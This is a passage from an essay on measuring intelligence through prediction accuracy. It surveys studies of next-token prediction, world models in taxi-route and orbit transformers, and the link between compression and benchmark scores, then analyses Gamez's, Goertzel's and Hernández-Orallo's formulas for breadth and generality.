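The small models in this comparison wrote much less coherently than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh all the ways the author might have continued, including details that don't affect the meaning, such as whether the author prefers "10%" or "ten per cent". Predicting web pages also takes a lot of general knowledge, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models may have won partly because they can store more of it than people can. The paper also points out that a model can beat people at next-token prediction and still be bad at planning.

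GPT-Neo-125M was better at guessing tokens than all sixty players, though it could do very little else. Anyone who used this game to measure intelligence in 2022 would have ranked the model above every one of them. Language models have since overtaken most people at many other tasks, including writing code.

Hurricane models are narrower still. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center in the 2026 season up to 6 September, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead. Its predictions of storm strength were about as accurate as the centre's. The centre's forecasters use AI models themselves, but they can also explain a warning to a mayor or learn to forecast something new, which the hurricane model can't do.

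### Taxi routes

A hurricane model obviously can't do other jobs, but it is harder to tell whether a predictor understands even its own subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, north-east, east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes varied slightly to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

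All three models almost always chose a legal next turn. The model trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, as we would expect if it had learned the city's layout.

The researchers then added detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal turns. Without detours, 99% of this model's routes were valid. With 1% of turns replaced, 69% were valid, and with 10% replaced, only 8% were. A driver with a map would have handled these detours easily. The researchers also tried to reconstruct a map from the routes of the model trained on random walks, and got streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

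A model can choose a legal move in a game 99% of the time and still have recovered almost none of the rules. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random without looking at the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are so rarely full. The researchers prove that a model must have recovered the rules if it separates legal from illegal moves perfectly in every possible position.

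Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-walk model had a good map after all. From the model's internal activity, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The model also used this map. When they edited the activity to represent a neighbouring intersection, the model usually chose the turn that would have been right from there.

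The model made mistakes because it lost track of its location. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the pattern for the current intersection became weak and a wrong one could take over. Such situations were very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct pattern, the share of rides that reached their destination despite hostile detours rose from 63% to 72%.

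The same methods found much poorer maps in the other two models:

| Training data | Next turn is legal | Valid routes with half of turns replaced | Intersections identified reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Varied shortest routes | about 100% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 97% | 99.6% |

The first two columns of results come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last comes from Beckmann and colleagues. The results in the last column depend on the method used. With a different method, Vafa and colleagues could identify the taxi's position in more than 90% of cases for all three models. A test of the next turn can't distinguish these models, but a test with detours separates them completely.

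### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also explains tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model trained on orbits would learn about gravity or only how to predict positions. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

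Next they gave it the correct gravitational force at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system, trained it a little more and asked for the force at the others. This tests how well a model can build on what it has learned, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. The predictions were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's answers. Newton's law says that

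$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One of them was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't mention distance at all. When the researchers replaced the language model with one that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

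The five formulas are less damning than they look, because a program that searches for formulas will probably return strange ones whenever the predictions are bad. Kepler would also have failed this test, since someone can have a coherent law of elliptical orbits without knowing anything about the force behind them.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained models that resemble each of the two astronomers. The earlier model had divided space into thousands of strips and had to learn from scratch which strips were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could see:

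| Positions the model could see | How well its internal activity encodes the ellipse ($R^2$) | How well it encodes the force ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The model given 100 positions fitted an ellipse to them, as Kepler did, and the model given two computed the force, as Newton did. The Keplerian model predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues expect the less accurate Newtonian model to do better in situations unlike its training, such as a planet passing a second star, but this is speculation.

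### Compression and benchmark scores

The best evidence in favour of accuracy comes from compression tests, which score how well a language model predicts ordinary text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, collected 31 public models from many developers and tested them on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area, they also had the models compress about 100 million characters of text, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. The text came from web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for coding, and academic papers for mathematics.

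The correlation between bits per character and the average benchmark score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. It is negative because fewer bits mean better prediction. Within each area, the correlation was about −0.95. Scores were typically about 3 points away from the line, and rewording the questions can change a score by that much.

The link between compression and test scores depended on matching the text to the test. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. For mathematics problems that the models solved by writing short programs, scores were more closely related to the compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers than to the compression of either alone.

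The researchers left three Qwen models out of the mathematics results because the models seemed to have been trained on benchmark questions. They had separate evidence of this, so the exclusion is less suspicious than dropping inconvenient results would normally be. The three models also did better on the benchmarks than would be expected from their compression. If anything, the problem shows an advantage of compression, since a tester can replace the text with newer text whenever it may have leaked.

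A more serious limitation is that the study covers only *base models*, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. That further training changes how a model predicts arbitrary text, so compression is a poor way to compare the chatbots people use.

Later studies generally find that better prediction goes with better performance, but they differ on how closely. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) tested coding models on more programming languages and tasks and found a logarithmic curve instead of a straight line. This makes little difference to a ranking, but it matters to anyone who, like Gamez, wants a ratio scale. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models of different sizes, trained in different ways, all fell on a single curve. Part of this evidence is nearly circular, because some tasks were too hard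 for the smaller models, so the researchers scored how well each model predicted the text of the correct answer, which is another measure of prediction. But average accuracy on five ordinary tests also followed a single curve.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found a much less consistent pattern when they re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly with better prediction on only 18 of them (39%). On others it got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly or showed no trend. Here too, the choice of text mattered. Which of two sets of training data looked better for a question-answering task depended on whether the researchers measured prediction on web pages or on computer code.

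Much of the difference between these studies probably comes from the models they used. Huang and colleagues deliberately used well-trained models and warn that their result may not hold for models too weak to do the tasks at all. A weak model can become much better at predicting text while still getting every mathematics problem wrong.

### Equal accuracy and unequal ability

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) describes models that had the same loss (the logarithmic score with the sign reversed) but differed in ability, which would not happen if loss measured ability. Larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, and models kept improving on those tasks if training continued after the loss had stopped falling. The differences were clearest when the loss was already close to the lowest possible, so accuracy was least useful for comparing the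 ability of the best predictors.

A model with a lower loss can also be worse at other tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a training setting that keeps their internal numbers small. In three of the five groups, some models with lower loss did worse than models with higher loss after further training on reasoning tasks. The eight small models in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) are weaker evidence. The one with the lowest loss wasn't the most accurate on benchmarks, but the differences were small enough to be noise, and every model trained with the paper's new methods did better on average than the ordinary one.

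*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that models kept improving on multiple-choice tests while their loss on new text got worse. This can happen because the loss depends on how many bits a model needs to encode the correct text, while the test result depends only on the difference between the right and wrong answers. Suppose a model needs 20 bits to encode the right answer to a question and 21 to encode a wrong one, and after more training it needs 22 and 26. It now gives both answers a lower probability, but the right answer's lead has grown from 1 bit to 4.

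These exceptions are mostly small compared with the differences among Huang's 31 models. Loss is a good way to tell a strong language model from a weak one, but it is a poor guide when two models are nearly equal.

### Human forecasters

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyses more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events during two years of a forecasting tournament on world politics. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, writing about the same research programme, report that better forecasters knew more about politics and scored higher on tests of fluid and crystallised intelligence. The tests included Raven's matrices and the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer.

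The correlations between accuracy and reasoning test scores were only about 0.2, so the test scores accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in accuracy. The true link is probably stronger, because the participants were more intelligent than average, and a correlation usually shrinks when the people in a sample are similar. Luck also affects forecasters' scores, which weakens the correlation further. But with a correlation this low, effort, knowledge and practice could explain much of the variation in accuracy, so a tester judging by accuracy could easily be wrong about which of two forecasters was more intelligent.

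In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), Chris Dawson of the University of Bath studied a much narrower kind of prediction, people's estimates of their own chances of survival. Neuroscience News' *Smarter Minds Predict Better* reports that the study covered 3,946 people over 50 in England. Those with high IQs made substantially smaller errors and gave less erratic answers. According to ScienceBlog, the lowest-scoring 2.5% made errors more than twice as large as those of the highest-scoring 2.5%.

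Dawson found the same pattern using genetic variants linked to IQ. Since people inherit such variants roughly at random, wealth or schooling is less likely to explain the result. In the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions*, Dawson says only that cognitive ability "may causally contribute" to people's errors. This caution is sensible because the same genes could affect the estimates in another way, such as through health.

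This study measured errors against official mortality statistics, not against when people actually died, so somebody with a serious illness who correctly expected to die early would count as inaccurate. An earlier study by Dawson, *Looking on the (B)right side of life* (2023), avoids this problem by comparing what 36,312 people in the UK expected to happen to their finances with what did happen, every year for a decade. People with lower cognitive scores were more likely to be too optimistic.

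### Varied material

The encouraging studies used more varied material than the discouraging ones. Huang and colleagues used text on many subjects, and Mellers and colleagues used questions about 199 different events. The orbit model was trained on millions of solar systems, but they all involved the same kind of motion.

The taxi models are the best evidence that variety matters. Random walks can go anywhere, but shortest routes never double back or take a wrong turn, so a model trained only on shortest routes gets no practice in recovering from a wrong turn. The random-walk model also had more training data (4.7 billion tokens, against 1.7 billion for the varied shortest routes), so variety may not be the whole explanation. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because Beckmann and colleagues found that much smaller models trained on random walks did just as well.

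Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They compared a model trained on championship games with one trained on artificial games, which contain many positions that good players would avoid. The two models performed similarly on the usual tests. But when the researchers forced unexpected moves, the model trained on artificial games still played legally almost every time, while the model trained on championship games failed immediately.

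A predictor tends to learn only what its predictions require. In their later study, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to reconstruct the whole board, and the models often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Such shortcuts are less likely to work when the questions are more varied, so a tester should ask for predictions about the results of unusual moves as well as about what normally happens next.

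Variety can't be the whole answer, however. The web pages that Shlegeris and colleagues used were extremely varied, yet tiny models beat people on them. Each of Dawson's studies covered a single subject, yet people's errors correlated with IQ. Nobody had trained those people only to estimate survival, so they had to use the same general abilities that help with an IQ test. A printed mortality table has none of those abilities, but it would make no errors by Dawson's measure because it contains the answers used to score the estimates.

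### Comparing people with machines

A correlation found only among people, or only among language models, doesn't show how to compare a person with a machine. Suppose people who guess 29% of tokens correctly average 60 out of 100 on a reasoning test, and each extra percentage point of accuracy goes with 2 more points on the test. GPT-Neo-125M guesses about 48% of tokens correctly on a similar collection of text. The same rule would give it 60 + 19 × 2 = 98 points, which is far too high for a model that struggled to write coherently.

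The rule fails because language models differ from people in ways that people don't differ from one another. All the players had human memories and had read no more than a person can read in a lifetime. Within those limits, someone who guesses words better probably also reasons better. A language model can guess better because it has processed far more text and kept more of it. The correlation among language models has different causes. Most models have similar designs and training data, and using more computing power tends to improve both their predictions and their benchmark scores.

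Among people, good forecasters tend to do well on Raven's matrices, but an AI system that ties with superforecasters on ForecastBench may not. The only way to find out is to give it reasoning tests too, and its scores on those need careful interpretation because it may have seen the questions before. Chen complains that journalists mislead the public by giving AI systems IQ tests and college entrance exams as if the scores meant the same as they do for people.

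A tester could justify a shared scale by checking whether people and machines with equal accuracy are also about equal at a wide range of other tasks. In 2022, the comparison on next-token prediction would have failed this check badly. The check is hard to carry out for crows, because there are few other tasks that crows, people and computer programs can all attempt.

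## Measure breadth across different environments

If an agent's results on one task don't show how well it would do on others, a tester has to try it in several environments and combine the results. Chen raises this point against Gamez's measure. Accuracy and success are the same thing for an AI system with only one goal, such as labelling photographs, but intelligent agents pursue many goals in many environments. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how much those goals and environments differ.

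Researchers have not agreed on how to count the differences between environments. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call an intelligence more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but they admit that they can't quantify that range. Gamez tries to quantify it with a formula that compares descriptions of the environments.

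### Gamez's formula

In the 2021 version of the measure, Gamez has agents predict their own future internal states, so a robot with only distance sensors doesn't have to predict colours. Each prediction is a set of probabilities. For example, an agent might give a 70% chance that one of its variables will be 35 two seconds from now and a 30% chance that it will be 37.

The tester compares these probabilities, $p_i$, with the real ones, $q_i$, using the *Hellinger distance*:

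$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Gamez subtracts it from 1 to get the *match*. If 35 and 37 are in fact equally likely, the distance is about 0.15 and the match about 0.85.

An agent's score in environment $e$ is the sum of its matches, adjusted for complexity:

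$$PI_e = \frac{K}{L} \sum_{s} \sum_{i} \sum_{t} \left(1 - H(P_{i,t}, I_{i,t})\right)$$

- $s$ runs over the distinct states of the environment. Two states are distinct only if the agent can tell them apart, so a light that flashes red-green is the same as one that flashes green-red to an agent that can't see colour.
- $i$ runs over the agent's internal states, and $t$ over the times for which it makes predictions.
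- $P_{i,t}$ is the prediction and $I_{i,t}$ is what the internal state turns out to be.
- $L$ is the length of the full list of predictions, and $K$ is its length after compression.

If an agent makes 1,000 predictions with an average match of 0.9, and the list of predictions compresses to a fifth of its length, the agent scores 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 180.

Simply adding up the scores from different environments would let an agent double its total by doing the same thing in two nearly identical places. Gamez therefore multiplies the sum by a similarity factor:

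$$P_c = \frac{K(x_1, \dots, x_n)}{K(x_1) + \dots + K(x_n)} \sum_{e=1}^{n} PI_e$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are descriptions of the environments and $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, which the tester again has to estimate by compression. The shortest description of two identical rooms is barely longer than that of one, so the factor is about 1/2 and the agent gets about the same total as it would from one room. If the environments have nothing in common, the factor is 1 and every score counts in full.

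### The maze and time-series experiments

Gamez tried the 2021 measure on a simulated agent in mazes made of walls, empty squares and rewards. The agent has four sensors, which detect what is in its own square and in the squares ahead, to its left and to its right. It can turn left or right, or jump forward if no wall is in the way. It uses past experience to predict what its sensors will show after each move. If it has no relevant experience, it gives every possible reading the same probability.

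The program finds the real probabilities by switching off the agent's learning and trying every movement in every location. It then switches learning back on and recalculates the score as the agent explores.

Gamez calls $P_c$ *crystallised* intelligence and defines *fluid* intelligence as the rate at which it changes:

$$P_f = \frac{dP_c}{dt}$$

If an agent's crystallised score rises from 20 to 50 in ten minutes, its fluid score over that time averages 3 per minute. This rate is only loosely related to what psychologists mean by fluid intelligence. An agent that has fully learned its maze has a fluid score of zero, even if it could learn the next maze as quickly as ever. The score also doubles if an agent moves twice as fast, even if it learns no more from each move. Measuring the rise per observation instead of per minute would correct for speed. To correct for what agents have already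 learned, a tester would have to put every agent in a new environment and compare their rates at the same stage.

In 2025, Gamez tested a revised version of the measure on an agent in a virtual maze and on another that predicted time-series data. The experiments show that a computer can calculate such scores for small systems, but they provide little evidence that the scores measure intelligence. Testing that would require comparing agents whose relative intelligence we already know, and neither experiment included a person or an animal.

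A simulation also avoids a problem with the Hellinger match, which rewards exaggeration when testers can compare forecasts only with single outcomes. The maze program can calculate the real probabilities, but tomorrow's weather happens only once. Suppose the chance of rain is 80%. A forecaster who says 80% gets a match of 0.68 if it rains and 0.26 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.59. One who says 100% gets 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.80. Testers who have only single outcomes should therefore use a proper scoring rule instead.

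### Copies of the same environment

The similarity factor works for two identical environments, but it fails for longer lists. Suppose an agent scores 10 in one environment and 2 in another, and the two are equally complex and unrelated. Then the tester adds an exact copy of one of them. A joint description of all three environments is no longer than a description of the original two, so the factor is 2/3:

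| Environments | Sum of scores | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original two | 10 + 2 = 12 | 1 | 12 |
| With a copy of the first | 10 + 10 + 2 = 22 | 2/3 | 14.7 |
| With a copy of the second | 10 + 2 + 2 = 14 | 2/3 | 9.3 |

The agent's score goes up or down depending on which environment the tester copied, even though the agent has shown no new ability in either case. When all the environments are equally complex and each is either unrelated to the others or an exact copy, the formula gives the average score multiplied by the number of different environments. Copies shift the average, so enough copies of the first environment would push the result towards 20, and enough copies of the second towards 4.

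Adding copies of an environment can also change which agent ranks first. Suppose another agent scores 4 and 9 in the two environments. It leads 13 to 12 on the original list, but trails 11.3 to 14.7 when a copy of the first environment is added.

The problem is much worse when the environments differ in complexity. Suppose the agent scores 10 in an environment with a complexity of 10 bits and 2 in one with a complexity of 1,000 bits. Adding a copy of the simple environment gives a factor of 1,010/1,020, or 0.99, so the copy counts almost in full and the result is 21.8. If the list includes the simple environment ten times, the result is 94. The complex environment could be a recording of static, since random noise has a very long description. A developer could therefore raise the result by listing one noisy environment and repeating an easy one as often as they liked.

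Giving each environment its own weight would work better than applying one factor to the whole list. The *conditional complexity* $K(x \mid y)$ measures how much information someone who already has $y$ still needs to describe $x$. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses it to judge whether two outputs of a system are independent. A tester could go through the list and weight each score by the share of the environment's description that is new given the earlier environments. A copy adds nothing new, so scores of 10 and 2 in two unrelated environments and 10 in a copy of the first would give 10 + 2 + 0 = 12, however complex the environments were. If two environments partly overlap, the weights depend on which comes first, so the tester would have to average over all possible orders.

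However the environments are weighted, a tester can choose unrelated ones that happen to suit one agent. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* argues that intelligence is always relative to some domain, and that this is "not a defect of the measure". That is a reasonable view of a single score, but anyone comparing two agents has to test both in the same environments and should say who chose them.

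### Other ways to raise the score

A little algebra shows what else the formula rewards. If an agent makes $N$ predictions of $b$ bits each with an average match of $a$, then $L = bN$ and the matches add up to $aN$. The score in one environment is therefore

$$PI_e = \frac{K}{bN} \times aN = \frac{Ka}{b}$$

An agent gets a high score by making accurate predictions that are hard to compress. The score also depends on how the predictions are written, so all agents need to use the same format. For example, writing each one-bit prediction as an eight-bit character leaves $K$ almost unchanged but multiplies $b$ by eight, so the score falls to about an eighth.

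An agent can score extremely well by memorising random strings. Suppose an agent has stored a million random bits and correctly predicts each one as the environment plays them back. The list of predictions doesn't compress, so the agent scores about a million. An agent that calculates the first million binary digits of pi would in practice score about a million too, because a file compressor can't detect that a short program can generate them. A tester can rule out memorisation by generating the environments after the agent is finished, since a stored string doesn't help the agent predict a new one.

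The formula also favours agents that have more to predict. Exact duplicates don't raise the score, because they lengthen the list of predictions without adding to $K$. But a robot with a million-pixel camera can score far more than one with a thousand-pixel camera running the same program, as long as the extra pixels show extra detail. Gamez points out that the score has no upper limit short of predicting every particle in the universe, and suggests taking a logarithm. A base-10 logarithm would turn scores of 1,000 and 1,000,000 into 3 and 6. The robot with the better camera would still score higher, and "twice as intelligent" would no longer mean anything, although Gamez wants a ratio scale.

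Internal counters, Gamez's own example of a loophole, add few points in any one environment, but a system has them in every environment. If they add 0.5 points per environment, they add 50 points across a hundred unrelated environments.

As a remedy, Gamez suggests weighting each internal state by its connection with the environment. The tester could measure this connection by mutual information or by *Granger causality*, which tests whether past values of one series help to forecast another. This should exclude plain counters, but a developer might get round it by making each counter also add up the readings of an easily predicted sensor. The weighting would also deny people credit for mental arithmetic done while waiting for a bus, because the arithmetic has no connection with the bus stop.

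Guessing earns credit as well. A sensor in the maze can report a wall, an empty square or a reward. An agent that knows nothing and gives each reading a probability of 1/3 gets a match of 0.35 with the actual reading. Its predictions are all the same, so the complexity factor removes nearly all of this credit. An equally ignorant agent could instead pick one reading at random each time and give it a probability of 1. It would be right a third of the time, for an average match of 0.33, and because its random predictions hardly compress, it would score far more than the first agent.

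Gamez proposes subtracting the match that a random distribution would get, but is unsure how to interpret the negative intelligence this would give some agents. A negative score would mean, as it did for Finley, that the agent did worse than the baseline. The subtraction is also necessary for a ratio scale. Without it, an agent with a match of 0.70 appears twice as good as one with a match of 0.35, even if a random distribution would also get 0.35.

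The 2025 version fixes at most some of these problems. It tests agents in their normal environment and accounts for the complexity of both the predictions and the environment as the agent perceives it. Using the normal environment makes it harder to pad a list with copies, though moving a tiger to a cage would still change its score. Accounting for the perceived environment might expose internal counters, since they add predictions without making the surroundings more complex. This is unlikely to help with memorised random strings, because in that case the environment is as complex as the predictions. Gamez's description includes no correction for guessing, and a sum of accuracies still favours agents that have more to predict.

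### Breadth as evenness

A total score doesn't show how an agent's performance varies across environments. A score of 12 across two unrelated environments could come from 6 in each or from 12 in one and 0 in the other. Two researchers have proposed reporting breadth as a separate number.

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted a rigorous way to tell general AI from narrow AI. Goertzel first measures how well an agent achieves goals, giving more weight to some goals and environments than to others, and then adds a measure of its degree of generality. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) calls this second measure *intellectual breadth*. If $c_k$ is the agent's competence in context $k$, the tester converts the competences into shares that add up to 1 and calculates their entropy:

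$$p_k = \frac{c_k}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad \text{breadth} = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Suppose a test covers tides, traffic, football and stock prices, with eight questions on each, one at each difficulty level from 1 to 8. A specialist answers only the tide questions correctly, and gets all of them. A generalist answers the two easiest questions in each subject. Both get 8 out of 32 right. The specialist's shares of correct answers across the four subjects are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so its breadth is 0 bits. The generalist has a quarter of its correct answers in each subject, so its breadth is 2 bits, the maximum for four subjects.

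Breadth measures how evenly an agent performs across subjects, regardless of how well it performs. An agent that answers only one question correctly in each subject also gets 2 bits, because it is equally bad at all of them. The tester should therefore always report the total alongside breadth.

Breadth also depends on how the tester divides the subjects. If the test had separate sections for the tides at Dover, Calais, Brest and Lisbon, the specialist could get full marks in all four, and its breadth would rise from 0 to 2 bits. The generalist would have seven equal scores and a breadth of 2.8 bits. Most of the gap between them would disappear, although neither agent had changed. This is the problem of copied environments again, and the entropy formula has no similarity factor to reduce it.

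### Generality up to a level of difficulty

In *I.G*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) starts with two agents that both average 0.8 on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, while the other scores 1 on four and 0 on the fifth. The first seems more general, and its scores vary much less. But variation is a poor measure of specialisation when tasks differ in difficulty, because an agent that completes every easy task and no hard ones has very uneven scores without being a specialist.

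Hernández-Orallo therefore calls an agent general if it can do everything up to some level of difficulty. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the agent does acceptably. Then

$$\text{capability } \Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad m = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

$$\text{spread} = \sqrt{2m - \Psi^2}, \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{\text{spread}}$$

Capability $\Psi$ is the total amount of success, and $m$ is larger when more of that success comes from hard tasks. For a given capability, $m$ is smallest when the agent succeeds at everything up to difficulty $\Psi$ and fails at everything harder. Then $m = \Psi^2/2$, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite.

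We can apply both proposals to the specialist and the generalist by treating level 1 as difficulties from 0 to 1, level 2 as difficulties from 1 to 2 and so on. It helps to add an erratic agent that answers only the two *hardest* questions in each subject:

| | Specialist | Generalist | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Intellectual breadth | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
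| Capability $\Psi$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $m$ | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Spread | 3.5 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Generality | 0.29 | infinite | 0.20 |

Both measures separate the specialist from the generalist, but they rate the erratic agent differently. Goertzel's formula gives it the maximum breadth because its success is spread evenly over the subjects. Hernández-Orallo's gives it the lowest generality of the three because it fails the easy questions. A human student is unlikely to get such results, but a program may solve hard problems of a familiar type and fail simple ones of another type.

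The generality metric doesn't require the tester to divide the tasks into subjects. The specialist scores low because it fails most of the easy questions, whatever they are about. The metric is also useful to people who rely on an agent. If an agent with perfect generality can do one task, it can do every easier one. Another agent with perfect generality and higher capability can do everything the first one can.

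An infinite score is awkward to report, so *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) also uses a version that runs from −1 to 1. An agent with the same success rate at every difficulty scores 0. The specialist scores 0, the generalist 1 and the erratic agent −1.

They applied it to people, animals and machines. In one test, 496 people looked for the route through a maze that collected the most dots. Their generality averaged 0.31 and had almost no correlation with capability (0.03), so the two numbers measure different things. On letter sequences from the C-Test, people's generality averaged 0.45. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard sequences of that type and missed easy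 ones of other types. Rats that had to remember up to 72 odours mostly scored close to 0 for generality, which means the number of odours was a poor guide to whether a rat would succeed.

The metric's weak point is that changing how difficulty is measured can change which program ranks highest. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort irises into three species. They first rated a flower as difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, and a neural network had the highest capability. When they instead measured difficulty by how many conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, a linear discriminant had the highest capability.

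Even stretching the scale can change the result. If each level from 3 upwards covered two units of difficulty instead of one, the scale would run to 14. The specialist's capability would rise to 0.25 × 14 = 3.5, while the generalist's would stay at 2, so they would no longer be tied. Difficulty for people also differs from difficulty for machines. A calculator can easily multiply two ten-digit numbers, which is hard for almost everyone, but it can't recognise a cup. On a scale based on people's results, it would look a lot like the erratic agent.

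### One number or a profile

Developers and journalists usually want one number, and they sometimes need one, such as when choosing a single system to buy. To produce it, someone has to decide how much each subject counts, and readers can't tell from the number alone what that person decided. If all four subjects in the example count equally, the specialist and the generalist tie. If tides count for half, the specialist wins with a weighted average of 0.5 × 8 = 4 to the generalist's 2. If tides count for a tenth, the generalist wins by 2 to 0.8.

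A single scale of intelligence can also mislead people about an agent's strengths. As *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out, writers such as Ray Kurzweil place narrow AI below people on such a scale because it can do so few things, even though it does some things better than any person. Someone who saw only the ranking might wrongly expect a person to beat a chess program.

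A profile, which lists the scores separately, avoids both problems. Gamez relied on a profile when arguing about safety in 2021. Machine learning systems already predicted better than people within the systems' specialties, but Gamez thought they posed no threat because they were very poor at predicting human psychology, the physical world or computer hacking. A regulator who looked only at the total could miss a sudden improvement in hacking, since a higher score in one area would barely change a sum over hundreds of environments.

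Profiles have drawbacks too. They often don't settle which agent is better, because the specialist predicts tides better and the generalist predicts everything else better. The tester still chooses the categories, and can make the specialist look versatile by listing many kinds of tide separately. An average for each subject can also hide differences between agents. For example, two agents may each get half of the traffic questions right, one by answering all the easy ones and the other by succeeding at random.

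A tester can reduce these problems by publishing skill scores in a table, with a row for each environment and a column for each level of difficulty. Readers can then apply their own weights. If the tester also wants to publish a total, they should fix its weights before seeing any results and report a measure of breadth beside it. Hernández-Orallo's metric is the better measure when there is a trusted difficulty scale, and Goertzel's is better when there isn't one but the subjects are clearly distinct. If the ranking of two agents reverses under different reasonable weights, the tester should report that neither is more intelligent overall.

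## Measure how far ahead predictions hold

Skill scores can still mislead if every question is about the next moment. Most things stay the same from one moment to the next, so an agent can be very accurate over short periods by assuming that nothing will change. A tester therefore also needs to know the agent's *horizon*, which is how far ahead its predictions stay better than the baseline.

### One step ahead and thirty steps ahead

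Suppose a road is either clear or blocked, and at every step it has a 5% chance of switching without warning. An agent that always predicts "the same as now" is right 95% of the time one step ahead.

To see how it does further ahead, let $p_h$ be the probability that the road is in its present state after $h$ steps. One step later, it will be in that state if it was there and didn't switch, or if it wasn't there and did:

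$$p_{h+1} = 0.95\,p_h + 0.05\,(1-p_h) = 0.05 + 0.9\,p_h$$

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives $p_{h+1} - 0.5 = 0.9\,(p_h - 0.5)$, so each step removes a tenth of the agent's advantage over coin-tossing. Since $p_0 = 1$,

$$p_h = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9^h$$

The agent's predictions are right 95% of the time at one step ahead, 67% at ten and 52% at thirty. The one-step score is high only because the road rarely changes within one step. If the tester checked the road ten times as often, the same agent's one-step score would be 99.5%.

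A mistake that matters later may also barely affect a one-step score. Suppose another agent wrongly believes that the chance of a switch is 1%. One step ahead, it gives a 99% chance of no change instead of 95%, which worsens its average Brier score by only (0.99 − 0.95)² = 0.0016. Twenty steps ahead, it gives 83% when the true figure is 56%, which worsens the score by 0.075, nearly fifty times as much. An agent with an exact one-step model of the road could apply it repeatedly to predict any distance ahead, but repetition magnifies small errors. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) describes a less artificial case, in which PANDA, a forecasting model trained on a large collection of chaotic systems, predicted a simulated food chain accurately for several cycles and then went wrong.

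### Drawing a skill curve

To draw a skill curve, the tester asks for predictions from many starting points at several distances, such as 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 steps, and calculates a separate skill score for each distance. (Meteorologists do much the same when they compare hurricane models at one, three and five days.)

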